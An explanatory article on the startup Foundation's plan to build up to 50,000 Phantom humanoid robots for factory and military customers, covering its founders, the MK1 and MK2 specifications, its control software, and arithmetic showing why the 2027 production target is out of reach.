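# Foundation's plan to build 50,000 Phantom humanoid robots for civilian and military use

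## What Foundation announced and who is behind it

Foundation Future Industries, or Foundation, is a San Francisco startup that makes a humanoid robot called the Phantom. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the company planned to build up to 50,000 Phantoms by the end of 2027. Its yearly targets were about 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027. Some would work in factories and warehouses. Others would go to the US military to move supplies, enter dangerous buildings ahead of soldiers and carry weapons.

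The plan reached a wide public through John Koetsier, who writes a technology column for Forbes. He interviewed Pathak for his podcast around Thanksgiving 2025 and published the column on 16 December, a date taken from the web address under a repost by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, Koetsier's own summary of the column, gave the number of robots as "up to 50,000". The day after the column appeared, Assembly Magazine (2025), a manufacturing trade title, printed the yearly targets and mentioned "lethal weaponry" among the loads a Phantom would carry.

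Pathak sounded less certain on the podcast than the headline suggested. In the full transcript, published in Koetsier's *Terminator?*, he put the chance of meeting the targets at "non-zero" and called the task "exceptionally hard". He also said that at some point the robot "would probably be pulling the trigger". The Forbes column, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, opens with the less qualified claim that Phantom "will both carry lethal weaponry and fight". The 50,000 figure is therefore best read as an upper limit that the chief executive hoped to reach, and the armed robot as an intention.

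Other outlets soon repeated the 50,000 figure. eWeek's *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027* mentioned both civilian and military customers and reported that Foundation would lease each robot for roughly $100,000 a year to a small number of governments and companies. TechCentral.ie wrongly described the plan as 50,000 robots "for the US military". When Pathak spoke to Koetsier, he didn't say how many of the 50,000 would go to civilian or military buyers, and the only robots he described as already at work were two in a car plant.

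### Why build a robot in human shape

A humanoid robot has a torso, a head and limbs, usually made of aluminium or plastic composite. Silicon Chip's *Humanoid Robots, Part 1* (2025) compares a humanoid's actuators, the motor units that move its joints, to muscles. Makers mostly give practical reasons for the human shape. Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the American robot maker Agility Robotics, told Fortune (2023) that his firm wanted "robots that can operate in human spaces" and had not set out to copy a person's looks.

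In *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, Pathak made a longer version of the case to Jan-Erik Asplund of the research firm Sacra. He said that he and a co-founder had toured factories and watched people work. Most tasks, such as carrying a car bumper, needed two hands. Many took place in cramped spaces, where he favored legs because a wheeled robot loses time whenever it turns. Conventional automation also requires a factory to rearrange its production line, which Pathak estimated takes 12 to 18 months to yield any benefit. A humanoid could instead replace a worker who quits, and he said some of these factories lose the equivalent of their whole workforce every year or two.

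The plan's timing depends on advances in software. Pathak argued that before about 2022, engineers had to write explicit rules for how a robot should respond to what its cameras saw, so robots worked only in surroundings arranged for them. Newer AI models can learn from examples how to turn sensor input directly into movement. Those examples are still scarce, and he expected that collecting enough from working robots would take perhaps a decade.

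LeBlanc, Foundation's other public voice, makes a military version of the argument. Armies already own enormous stocks of rifles, grenade launchers and vehicles made for human hands, and he told Time magazine that a robot with hands could use them as they are. The Independent (Uganda) reprinted the Time report as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026).

For these reasons, a humanoid would be useful if it worked well, but engineers outside the company are cautious about whether it would. A lecture summary by Tairan He of the chipmaker Nvidia, in IEEE RAS's *Video Friday*, calls reliable operation in the real world "a fundamental challenge" for humanoids. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* notes that the ground robots armies use run on wheels, tracks or four legs because they are simple, cheap and expendable.

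### Dual use, teleoperation and autonomy

Pathak told Asplund that he had at first wanted to sell only to defence customers, because he thought the armed forces were the best place to learn how to build in remote and hostile places. But the first jobs the Defense Department had in mind were maintenance and logistics, which factories also need done, so he decided to make one dual-use robot for both military and civilian customers. Some competitors have refused to serve both markets. According to Pathak, Figure, an American humanoid maker that he regarded as his closest rival in industry, has sworn off defence work.

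Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot directly from a distance, for example with a headset. An autonomous robot works out its own movements from what its sensors detect. In practice companies mix the two. Pathak said he wanted the robot's software to run the job and a person to take over remotely when it makes a mistake, so that the production line does not stop. Foundation would then label the recording of that correction and train the software on it, so that the robot should need less help next time.

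He did not want to rely on remote control alone because a robot that works three shifts a day needs three operators. At that ratio, 10,000 robots would need 30,000 operators, which he called "a logistical nightmare". At the same ratio, the full 50,000 would need 150,000. The plan therefore assumes that the robots will do most of their work without a person steering them.

Pathak told Koetsier that Phantom would be "autonomous on how, but not on what", as he said military drones are today. The robot would work out how to walk through a building, while a person would decide where it went and what it shot at. It would then fire only on a human's order, provided that its makers and users kept to that division.

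### The three founders

Pathak, Mike LeBlanc and Arjun Sethi founded Foundation, originally called Foundation Robotics Labs, in 2024. A June 2024 CNBC report carried by NECN gives the founding month as April, while *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人* (刘, 2026) gives May.

Pathak studied electrical engineering and told Asplund that he went into software only because nobody would fund the hardware company he wanted to build. His software company, Synapse, connected financial apps to banks. According to American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*, it filed for bankruptcy in the same month that Foundation began, with an estimated $85 million of customers' money missing. Pathak named the new firm after Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The master plan on its website starts with Phantom, followed by a robot-built base in Antarctica or somewhere equally remote,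 and then a city-like base on the Moon. Pathak told Koetsier that leasing robots on a large scale would pay for all this, which partly explains why the targets are so high.

LeBlanc supplied the military background, having served 14 years in the Marine Corps, where he became a major and went on more than 300 combat missions. He then co-founded Cobalt Robotics, a maker of security robots, and raised $120 million for it, according to The Robot Report's *From Combat to Space*. Pathak said in late 2025 that LeBlanc handled nearly all of Foundation's sales himself. LeBlanc later held the title of president. He has argued for armed humanoids more strongly than Pathak, speaking of "a moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of soldiers.

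Sethi, one of the three founders, ran Tribe Capital, the venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California, that led Foundation's first funding round of $11 million. Pathak also described him to Koetsier as "an ex–Pentagon person," but CNBC and The Next Web mention only his work at Tribe.

That first round damaged the company's credibility. A document that circulated among investors in June 2024 claimed that General Motors had committed to invest, was expected to place a $300 million order and had given Foundation access to its factories to collect training data. GM told CNBC that it had never had any agreement with the company and that claims to the contrary were "fabricated". GM had met Foundation's executives a few times. LeBlanc confirmed GM's account and said he was embarrassed that such material existed, but defended the engineering as "really incredible". Pathak did not answer CNBC's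 messages. The episode is a good reason to seek outside confirmation of Foundation's claims about customers and orders.

### What Boardwalk Robotics brought

Koetsier asked Pathak how a company about 18 months old could already have a robot at work. Part of the answer was that Foundation had bought some of the technology. Pathak mentioned an AI research laboratory in Munich and a hardware company that "gave us really good actuators", without naming either. The hardware company was very probably Boardwalk Robotics. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Foundation acquired Boardwalk in 2024. Boardwalk had collaborated on Alex, an earlier general-purpose humanoid whose joints use cycloidal gearboxes, and The Next Web lists cycloidal actuators among Phantom's parts.

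The gearbox matters because its ratio affects both the size of the motor and whether the joint needs a force sensor. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot's joint needs gears to slow it down and strengthen it. Many robots use a ratio of 50 to 1 or more, which allows a small motor but requires an expensive sensor to measure how hard the joint is pushing. A ratio of about 6 to 1 gives a quick joint that yields when a person pushes back, but it needs a wide, heavy motor. Alex's actuators have a fairly low ratio, chosen so that the joint still yields and can control its force without the sensor, yet produces high force from a motor of moderate size. Pathak described Phantom's joints in much the same way, saying that they give when pushed. He said that with this design, Foundation had a working upper body by January 2025 and a walking robot by that November.

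Pathak said the two purchases helped him recruit engineers from Tesla, SpaceX, Boston Dynamics and the humanoid maker 1X, but he did not say how many of the acquired companies' own staff stayed. The Boardwalk purchase also included government research contracts, among them a US Air Force award of about $1.8 million.

### Chronology

- April 2024: Synapse files for bankruptcy; Pathak, LeBlanc and Sethi start Foundation.
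- June 2024: General Motors denies having any agreement with Foundation.
- August 2024: Pathak says Foundation has raised $11 million.
- 2024: Foundation buys Boardwalk Robotics.
- November 2025: Pathak tells Koetsier that two Phantoms are working in a car plant.
- 16 December 2025: Forbes publishes Koetsier's column on the 50,000-robot plan.
- February 2026: Two Phantom MK1 robots go to Ukraine for testing.
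- April 2026: Eric Trump, a son of the US president and an adviser to Foundation, promotes its $24 million of Pentagon research contracts on television.
- 23 July 2026: Foundation announces a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, as 刘 reports.
- August 2026: The Department of Homeland Security states that it has no pilots or active prime contracts with Foundation, in *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026).
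- August 2026: Foundation pays its staff about two days late, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026).
- 30 October 2026: Foundation misses its payroll.
- 11 November 2026: The Financial Times reports that Foundation is in talks with Israel's military.
- November 2026: Foundation launches the Phantom MK2.
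- 25 November 2026: Foundation dismisses LeBlanc, "for cause" according to Foundation Future Industries.
- Early December 2026: LeBlanc sues Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder*; no court has ruled on the claims.
- 7 December 2026: Foundation announces two new directors.

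## The Phantom robot and what it can do

Foundation has shown two versions of the Phantom. Journalists have handled the MK1, which is also the version that went to Ukraine. According to *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (이, 2026), Foundation designed the MK2 to fix the MK1's main faults and unveiled it on 18 November 2026. Almost every figure for either robot comes from the company.

### The Phantom MK1

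The MK1 is about as big as an adult man. *Ultimate Warrior?*, a Newsweek report (Miller, 2025), describes a steel and plastic machine that is 5 feet 9 inches (1.75 m) tall, weighs 176 pounds (80 kg) and walks at nearly 4 miles an hour, a brisk human pace. Foundation's product page lists the same weight and a matching speed, but a height of 1.8 m. The two heights may belong to different builds, since Pathak told Asplund that the robot was then about 5 feet 6 inches tall and that the next one would be four or five inches taller.

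Sources disagree on the payload. Foundation's product page lists both 20 kg and 40 kg. Trade publications such as Electronics360 give 44 pounds (20 kg). Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, which reports Pathak's interview with Euronews, gives 25 to 30 kg. *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов* (Antipov, 2026) gives 23 to 27 kg.

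A payload figure means little unless the maker also says how far from the body the robot holds the load. To hold a load, a joint has to supply torque, or turning force, equal to the load's weight multiplied by its distance from the joint. Foundation lists 119 newton-metres (Nm) for the shoulder. A 20 kg load weighs about 196 newtons, so holding it 0.6 m from the shoulder takes 118 Nm, before counting the weight of the arm. One arm at full stretch would be at its limit with 20 kg, and two arms could share 40 kg. That may be where the two figures on the product page come from, though Foundation doesn't explain them.

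The MK1 senses its surroundings mostly with cameras and has no lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Robozaps' *Phantom MK1*, a listing on a robot marketplace, lists six cameras with a nearly all-round view, an inertial unit that detects tilt and acceleration, encoders that measure the angle of each joint, and a 3D infrared sensor. Cameras generally cost less than lidar, but the software has to work out distances from images, which is harder in darkness, smoke or dust.

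Foundation says the Phantom has 29 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. *Phantom MK1*, an entry in the trade directory Humanoid.Guide, lists 19 in the upper body, which would leave ten for the legs. The directory classes the robot as a prototype and marks the entry "Not Verified".

Sources conflict on whether the Phantom has a battery. A picture on Foundation's product page shows batteries in the torso, and eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026) reported that they ran down too quickly for extended use. But Humanoid.Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, a summary of a BBC reporter's visit in June 2026, says the MK1 has no battery. Perhaps the robot the BBC saw ran from a cable. The product page doesn't give a battery capacity or running time.

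### Gears, force and falls

Ignoring friction, a joint with a gear ratio of N to 1 gets N times the motor's torque and turns at one Nth of its speed. If a motor produces 3 Nm at 90 radians a second, a 10 to 1 gearbox delivers 30 Nm at 9 radians a second, and a 50 to 1 gearbox delivers 150 Nm at 1.8 radians a second. The power is 270 watts in both cases. Foundation claims that its actuator has a peak torque of 160 Nm and a top speed of 9 radians a second, or about one and a half turns a second, on a 48-volt supply. A motor can rarely deliver its peak torque and its top speed at the same time.

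The gear ratio also affects how the joint handles an impact. When an outside force pushes on the limb, it drives the gearbox in reverse, and with a ratio of N to 1 the motor has to spin N times as fast as the joint moves. The rotor's inertia resists this change of speed, and its effect at the joint is multiplied by the square of the ratio, which is 36 at 6 to 1 and 2,500 at 50 to 1. When a robot falls and a hand or knee hits the floor, the joint has to fold within a few hundredths of a second. A joint with a low ratio can give way in that time, but a highly geared one can't, so the force passes through the gear teeth and may break them.

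Foundation uses a cycloidal gearbox, in which a disc with rounded lobes rolls inside a ring of pins. Many lobes press on pins at once, sharing the load that an ordinary pair of gears would pass through one or two teeth. The company says less than 1 Nm of torque can turn its actuator backwards. At the end of a half-metre forearm, 1 Nm equals a push of 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object.

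This figure is very low, but it mostly describes friction when the joint moves slowly. In a sudden impact, the rotor's inertia matters more, and the product page gives neither that nor the gear ratio. The figure therefore doesn't show whether a Phantom can survive a fall.

Pathak told Euronews, according to Politis, that the robot's tolerance of falls would rise from 12–15 G in the MK1 to nearly 100 G in its successor, where 1 G is the acceleration due to gravity. The average deceleration in G is the height of the fall divided by the distance over which the falling part stops. A part that drops one metre and stops within one centimetre undergoes 100 G. To keep it within 12 to 15 G, padding or folding joints would have to spread the stop over 7 or 8 centimetres. A fall onto a concrete floor could easily exceed the MK1's limit. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота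 Phantom MK2* (2026) lists stronger joints among the needs that field trials revealed.

### How the software controls the robot

A humanoid has to correct its balance constantly, even when standing still. The inertial unit measures how far the body is tilting, the encoders track where the limbs are, and the control software calculates how hard each joint must push to keep the robot's weight over its feet. Foundation says its actuators respond in under 10 milliseconds, which would allow about 100 corrections a second. Walking uses the same loop, but the software must also determine where each foot lands. TechCentral.ie reported that the balancing system copes with rough ground, stairs and loads.

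Humanoid robots in general keep their balance very well but often need special training for each kind of terrain, according to WIRED's July 2026 article on Foundation, which ИноСМИ published in Russian as *Стартап Трампа собрался вооружить роботов. Эксперты дают разные оценки* (2026). The article describes handling objects as one of the hardest unsolved problems.

The robot first needs a plan for its task. Pathak told Asplund that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes a "recipe" based on an instruction and a view of the surroundings. If someone asks for something healthy to eat, the model might choose an apple and list the steps for grasping it, carrying it and putting it on a table at known coordinates. Pathak regarded this planning as nearly a commodity, because a company can adapt Llama, Meta's open model, to do it.

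A language model can't work out how to move an arm, however, so Foundation was building a separate action model to turn each line of the recipe into movements, such as shifting the right hand from one position to another and closing the grip. Pathak said nothing off the shelf was any good. He had chosen what he called "state-based models", which he considered far more efficient when training data are scarce. The term usually refers to software that works from a compact description of where the robot and the objects are, rather than directly from every pixel of an image.

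According to Humanoid.Guide, Foundation's Cortex control system combines a reasoning model, which learns from examples of a specific task, with a broader world model, which learns from internet videos and the robot's own contact with objects. A user can set a goal such as moving supplies or mapping a building, but only if the robot has already trained on demonstrations of that task.

Cortex II, the version that Foundation launched with the MK2, learns by watching people work. Pathak says 60 demonstrations are enough for some tasks, according to Antipov. That is believable for a narrow job, and if each demonstration lasted a minute, one worker could record all 60 in an hour. But the number is hard to interpret without a success rate or any indication of how much the objects and the room can differ from those in the demonstrations. A robot that has learned to move one kind of crate from one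 shelf may fail when the crate is wet or the shelf is higher. Pathak's own estimate that it will take a decade to gather data for general-purpose skills suggests that 60 demonstrations teach a much more limited skill.

When the software fails, a person takes over by teleoperation. Hamamoto, of the consultancy TIMEWELL, describes a Foundation demonstration in which the operator puts on a virtual-reality headset, calibrates the system to his or her body and double-taps to take control. The robot's hands then copy the operator's in near-real time until the operator double-taps again. Pathak told Asplund that a car without self-driving is still useful because its owner can drive it, but if robots are "not autonomous, they're providing no value".

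### What journalists saw

Reporters who have seen the MK1 say it works as a demonstration but can do little more. Foundation brought one to Newsweek's New York office in November 2025, where Pathak talked about robots refuelling aircraft and breaking through barriers in combat zones. Newsweek wrote that the demonstration "showed there is still a ways to go".

In *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, a video report for the technology site CNET, Orrall controlled the robot at the company's San Francisco headquarters with a headset that tracked his hands. The video shows the MK1 punching, walking, falling over and doing the robot dance. The robot was copying Orrall's movements in the dance, which is evidence of responsive joints and a working remote link, but not of what the robot can do without a person.

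The BBC's visit in June 2026 produced the most detailed list of faults. The MK1 handled children's blocks, walked and kept its footing when someone pushed it. But it could not get up after a fall, it had no protection against dust or water, and its hands were too weak and clumsy for demanding work. Any of these faults would be a serious handicap outdoors. If the robot fell somewhere dangerous, a person would have to fetch it, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot.

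Demonstrations like these can also mislead, because viewers often can't tell whether a person is steering the robot. WIRED reported that Foundation, like other companies in the field, often portrays its robots as fully autonomous. Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, led a project that involved Boardwalk Robotics, the firm Foundation bought in 2024. He told WIRED that it is very hard to separate the real state of humanoid robotics from its potential. To the BBC he gave the example of a robot that has to jump through an unknown window, land on uneven ground and immediately start work in an unfamiliar building.

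Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and emeritus professor at MIT, was more pessimistic. He told WIRED that teaching humanoids to work in difficult and unfamiliar places would take more than ten years, and that going from a laboratory prototype to real use always takes at least ten more. An engineer who knows Foundation's work, and who spoke to WIRED anonymously, was more optimistic about a narrower task than the general competence Brooks was discussing. He thought robots able to go first through a door, a short and very dangerous job, were so close that he was surprised armies weren't using them yet.

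### Evidence of factory work

Factories should be easier for the robots than battlefields because the floors are flat and the task stays the same all day. Pathak told Asplund, apparently in early 2025, that Foundation would deliver its first robots to a carmaker that April and May. By November he said two were working in a car plant. Particle.news' *Phantom MK‑1 Humanoid Robots Enter Ukraine Frontline Tests*, which summarises a Time report from March 2026, says that companies already use the robots in factories and shipyards. One video on Foundation's product page is labelled "Beverage Manufacturing".

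Neither Particle.news nor the product page gives the robots' working speed, their failure rate or whether the customers pay for them. The product page advertises "Very High Uptime" but gives no figure. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps, which sells robots, told the BBC that today's commercial humanoids can barely manage warehouse packing.

The failure rate strongly affects how many robots one person can supervise. If a robot repeats a task once a minute, it makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift. At a 99% success rate, a person has to step in about five times a shift, compared with 48 times at 90%. If each rescue takes two minutes, the robot with the 99% success rate needs about ten minutes of an operator's time per shift, so one person could in principle look after dozens. At 90%, each robot needs 96 minutes, and one person could look after five at most. Both robots would look competent in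 a short video. Foundation's case for replacing workers depends on whether the Phantom's success rate is closer to 99% or 90%, and a single month of a customer's production logs would help considerably to show which.

### The Phantom MK2

Foundation's promises for the second model grew quickly. The research firm Sacra at one point expected it to carry 30% more, or 26 kg on a base of 20 kg. By March 2026 the promised payload was 80 kg, in a waterproof robot due the following month, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*. In April Pathak said it would be the strongest humanoid in the world, according to Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*. Foundation launched the robot in November, seven months late, with a claimed payload of 90 kg.

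The table sets the two models side by side. The MK2 figures are all Foundation's, mostly as Antipov reported them.

| | Phantom MK1 | Phantom MK2 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.75 to 1.8 m | 1.83 m |
| Weight | 80 kg | about 88 kg |
| Payload | usually 20 kg; sources range up to 40 kg | 90 kg, held close to the body |
| Battery | no capacity given | 3 kWh |
| Running time | too short for extended use | 4 to 6 hours, less at full load |
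| Dust and water | no protection | IP67 |
| Tolerance of falls | 12 to 15 G | nearly 100 G |
| Getting up after a fall | cannot | a design aim; no independent test |
| Damaged joints | no information | replaceable on site |
| Control software | Cortex | Cortex II |

The payload figures can't be compared directly, because the 90 kg figure applies only to a load held close to the body. Holding that load, which weighs 883 newtons, 0.6 m from the shoulders would require about 265 Nm from each shoulder joint, more than twice what Foundation lists for the MK1. At 0.2 m, each joint would need 88 Nm, which even the older MK1 shoulder could supply. The shoulders could therefore plausibly support a heavy box held against the chest, but they could not lift the same box onto a high shelf. Carrying the box is harder on the legs, because at every step one leg has to support both the robot and its load,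 about 178 kg.

Pathak says the new joint modules are about a quarter smaller than the old ones and perform more than one and a half times as well. Workers can replace a damaged module on the spot, which should help customers far from a repair shop. In June Foundation also promised stronger and more capable hands. Antipov's account of the launch includes no measurements of the hands, so it is unclear whether Foundation has fixed one of the MK1's most important weaknesses.

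IP67 is an ingress protection (IP) rating, an international measure of how well a casing keeps out solids and water. The 6, the highest grade for solids, means no dust gets in. The 7 means the equipment survives half an hour under up to one metre of water. That is ample for rain and dusty roads. The rating alone doesn't cover strong jets of water, such as a pressure washer's, or the effects of cold, salt or months of walking on the seals. It would also be worth checking whether the seals still hold after someone changes a joint in the field.

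The MK2's 3-kilowatt-hour battery lasts four to six hours, so it supplies an average of 500 to 750 watts to the motors, computers and sensors. A single MK1 actuator delivering its peak torque at its top speed would put out 1,440 watts. The MK2 can therefore last four to six hours only if its joints spend most of that time working far below their limits.

Carrying a heavy load would shorten the time considerably, mainly because the motors have to hold the load up. An electric motor uses current to maintain a force even when nothing moves, and the heat it wastes rises with the square of that force. With 90 kg on board, the legs support about twice the usual weight, so their motors would waste roughly four times as much heat. Lifting the load uses little energy by comparison, only about a quarter of a watt-hour to raise 90 kg by one metre.

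If the leg motors wasted 150 watts when the robot carried nothing, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would waste 600 watts when it was fully loaded. Average demand would rise from 500–750 watts to 950–1,200 watts, and the battery would last between two and a half hours and a little over three. Heat might stop the robot even sooner, because the sealed casing that keeps water out also slows the escape of heat. Even at the advertised running times, around-the-clock factory work would take four to six full charges a day.

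Griffin told the BBC that six hours would be "very impressive" if Foundation could deliver it. So far the company has released its own videos of a load test on a special rig and of the robot working in water and dust. Antipov notes that no independent test has confirmed that the MK2 can carry its maximum load in bad weather. A rig test can show that the joints bear the weight, but a customer would also need to know how far the robot can walk with 90 kg over wet, uneven ground, and whether it can get up if it slips.

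## Can 50,000 robots be built by the end of 2027?

Foundation will almost certainly not build 50,000 robots by the end of 2027. In November 2026 it was planning far fewer. Antipov reported that it would start building the MK2 in early 2027, with a few hundred robots at first and a few thousand by the end of the year. Even 3,000 robots would be 6% of the original target.

### What the 50,000 figure means

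Foundation's original target was a three-year total that covered every kind of customer. The company first planned to build 100 robots in 2025, and Koetsier still gave that number when he interviewed Pathak in November. Pathak answered that the company would "definitely end up over 40 units" that year but might not reach 100. By the time Assembly Magazine printed the schedule a few weeks later, Foundation had cut the 2025 target to 40 and left the two much larger yearly targets unchanged.

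Pathak's revenue estimates confirm that 50,000 is the sum of the yearly figures. He told Koetsier that 10,000 robots would bring in about $1 billion a year, and that 40,000 the following year would make it about $5 billion. At $100,000 per robot, 40,000 robots would bring in only $4 billion, so the $5 billion includes the first 10,000.

Most later figures are yearly rates, which are easy to confuse with this total. The Next Web gives a long-term target of 30,000 robots a year, which is lower than the 40,000 planned for 2027. A June 2026 BBC article, reproduced in Simplify's job listing *Chief Designer*, reported a goal of at least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027. Foundation could meet that goal by building about 3,300 robots in December 2027, even if it had built very few before then. CNBC's reporting from about the same time, relayed in Babel's *CNBC*, mentions only "thousands of robots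 each year".

In July 2026, Pathak used the 50,000 figure differently, as the yearly capacity of a factory that Foundation had not begun to build. In its summary of that news, Simplify described this as a target of 50,000 robots "next year", which Pathak had not promised.

### How fast output would have to grow

Foundation's targets were 10,000 robots in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027, which are 250 and 1,000 times the 40 it made in 2025. The Next Web spreads the 250-fold increase over two years, but the plan called for it in one. At 40 robots a year, the company finishes one every nine days. To make 40,000, it would have to finish about 110 every day of the year, or one every 13 minutes around the clock. With 250 working days, it would need to finish 160 a day.

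Suppliers would have to grow just as fast. If each robot has 29 powered joints, as Foundation says the MK1 does, 40,000 robots need 1.16 million actuators, or nearly 3,200 a day, not counting spares. A shortage of motors, gearboxes or any other part would leave robots unfinished.

Pathak wanted to build a couple of hundred robots in the first quarter of 2026, perhaps 1,000 in the second, and about 5,000 in each of the last two. He thought Foundation had "a decent shot" at that year's target, but gave the plan as a whole only a "non-zero" chance.

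This schedule left almost no room for delay, because nearly 90% of the robots were due in the second half of 2026. If every step had slipped by six months, Foundation would have finished the year with about 1,200 robots instead of 10,000 or more, and the MK2 came out seven months late.

Foundation also assembled its robots mostly by hand and expected to keep doing so through 2026. Pathak said it had built its first manufacturing cell next to its San Francisco design studio to learn the process. His head of manufacturing was a former Tesla director who had worked on increasing production of the Model X and Model Y. Pathak concluded from Tesla's experience that a company that automates too early builds its wrong assumptions into the machinery. He added that a humanoid is small enough for people to assemble without very large machines, and that making one takes fewer precision machines than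 making an iPhone.

Hand assembly is a sensible way to build the first few hundred robots, while engineers are still changing the design. But output grows only as fast as a company can hire and train people. Foundation hasn't published how many hours each robot takes to assemble. If it were 100, 40,000 robots would take 4 million hours, a year's work for about 2,200 full-time assemblers. Simplify puts Foundation's entire staff at 51 to 200 people.

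A simpler design should reduce the hours needed to build each robot. The Next Web reported that the MK2 would have cast-moulded bodywork, which is quicker to make, and InternetUA reported that engineers simplified the construction. But these changes also mean that Foundation would start producing a largely new machine in 2027, with little experience of building it.

### What customers would pay

Foundation leases its industrial robots under a model known as robots-as-a-service. The customer pays a yearly fee, and Foundation is responsible for keeping the robots running. Sacra describes Foundation as supplying a fleet under a service contract. The fee was still about $100,000 per robot per year in July 2026, when Pathak spoke to the Reuters reporter Jain.

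At that price, 50,000 robots would bring in $5 billion a year, but only once all of them were at work. If Foundation had delivered the 40,000 robots evenly over 2027, they would have worked for half the year on average and brought in $2 billion. The robots delivered in 2026 would have added $1 billion, for total 2027 revenue of about $3 billion.

The lease saves a factory money if the robot replaces enough paid work. According to eWeek, Foundation estimates that a Phantom working nearly 24 hours a day could replace three to five people. The company puts the saving at up to $166,000 a year, or $90,000 after allowing for downtime and human supervision.

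If the higher figure is what remains after the lease, the robot would have to replace labour worth $266,000. That is about $89,000 for each of three workers, a plausible cost for an American factory once benefits are included. But the estimate depends heavily on the robot's speed. A robot that worked all three shifts at 38% of a person's pace would replace only about $100,000 of labour, and the customer would save nothing. When eWeek published the estimate in December 2025, neither Foundation nor its competitors had shown that a humanoid could keep up with people in complex real-world work.

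Pathak did not expect to need a larger sales force. He wanted about five large deals rather than 50 small ones, and thought each could grow to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But for five customers to take all 50,000 robots, they would have to take an average of 10,000 each and pay Foundation an average of $1 billion a year each. No order of that size is publicly known.

Jain reported that Foundation sells robots to the government for materials handling and reconnaissance at $300,000 each, equal to three years of industrial lease payments. This was a change from November 2025, when Pathak told Koetsier that the company leased its robots and would probably continue to do so. Sales would suit a young manufacturer because the money arrives around delivery rather than over several years. But Foundation's $24 million of Pentagon research contracts would pay for only 80 robots at this price,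 even if all of it went on hardware.

### What the robots would cost to build

Sacra lists the cost of leasing out robots among the main risks to Foundation. The company has to pay for manufacturing, stock and field service before it earns any revenue, and then has to maintain, upgrade and replace the robots.

The Next Web puts the "unit cost" of an MK1 at about $150,000 but doesn't make clear whether this is what Foundation spends or what a buyer would pay. If it is the cost of building one, lease payments would cover it in 18 months, excluding maintenance. Pathak hopes the robots will last six to eight years, so each could bring in $600,000 or more. This would be a very good business if the robots lasted and customers kept renewing.

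The difficulty is the upfront cost. At $150,000 each, 50,000 robots would cost $7.5 billion. The Next Web estimated in spring 2026 that Foundation had raised roughly $21 million, enough to build 140 robots. Lenders might finance a fleet if solvent customers had already signed long leases for it, so the lack of orders affects production as well as revenue.

Foundation aims to eventually bring the cost per robot below $20,000, according to the BBC and Humanoid.Guide. In many industries, costs fall by about 20% each time cumulative output doubles. Going from 40 robots to 50,000 takes a little more than ten doublings, so costs would need to fall by about 18% per doubling to get from $150,000 to $20,000, which is ambitious but not unusual. On the same curve, a robot would still cost about $44,000 to build after the first 3,000. Because the low cost depends on high volume, Foundation can't count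 on it while raising money for the first few thousand robots.

One competitor's prices suggest that the goal is realistic for at least one manufacturer. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, will charge more than 300,000 yuan, or about $45,000, for its IRON humanoid and expects a profit margin of around 50%, according to Modern Robotics' *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026). This implies a cost of roughly $22,000 per robot. But IRON weighs only 62 kg, and its first jobs will be in shops and museums rather than heavy industry. XPeng also had not begun mass production when it gave these figures.

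Pathak says the materials and parts for the MK2 cost half as much as those for the MK1. He also says Foundation already buys most of its components in the United States and allied countries. This should appeal to the Pentagon, but it may make Chinese makers' costs harder to match.

### How the target shrank in 2026

Foundation scaled back its stated plans over a year, first for the size and timing of its factories and then for the number of robots.

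| Date | Plan | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10,000 robots in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027 | Koetsier |
| June 2026 | At least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027 | BBC |
| July 2026 | A factory for 5,000 a year to open in October; construction of one for 50,000 a year to start in early 2027 | Jain |
| November 2026 | A few hundred MK2s from early 2027, rising to a few thousand by the end of the year | Antipov |

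Even under the July plan, Foundation could not have built 50,000 robots by the end of 2027. If the first factory had opened on 1 October 2026 and run at full capacity from that day, it would have made 6,250 robots by the end of 2027. The second factory would have had to make almost all of the other 43,750, which takes ten and a half months at full capacity. It would have had to reach full capacity by mid-February 2027, about when Pathak expected construction to begin.

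The founders also said Foundation planned to move to a larger space and produce 5,000 robots in 2027, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). That target fits the first factory alone and was much more believable, though it was still more than 100 times what Foundation had expected to build in 2025.

There is no public evidence that the factory opened in October. Foundation missed payroll at the end of that month, according to Wilkins, and by the time it launched the MK2 in November, it was promising to start production in California early the next year. A few thousand robots "by the end of the year" could mean the total for 2027 or the yearly rate that Foundation hopes to reach by December. If it means the rate, the total for 2027 will be lower.

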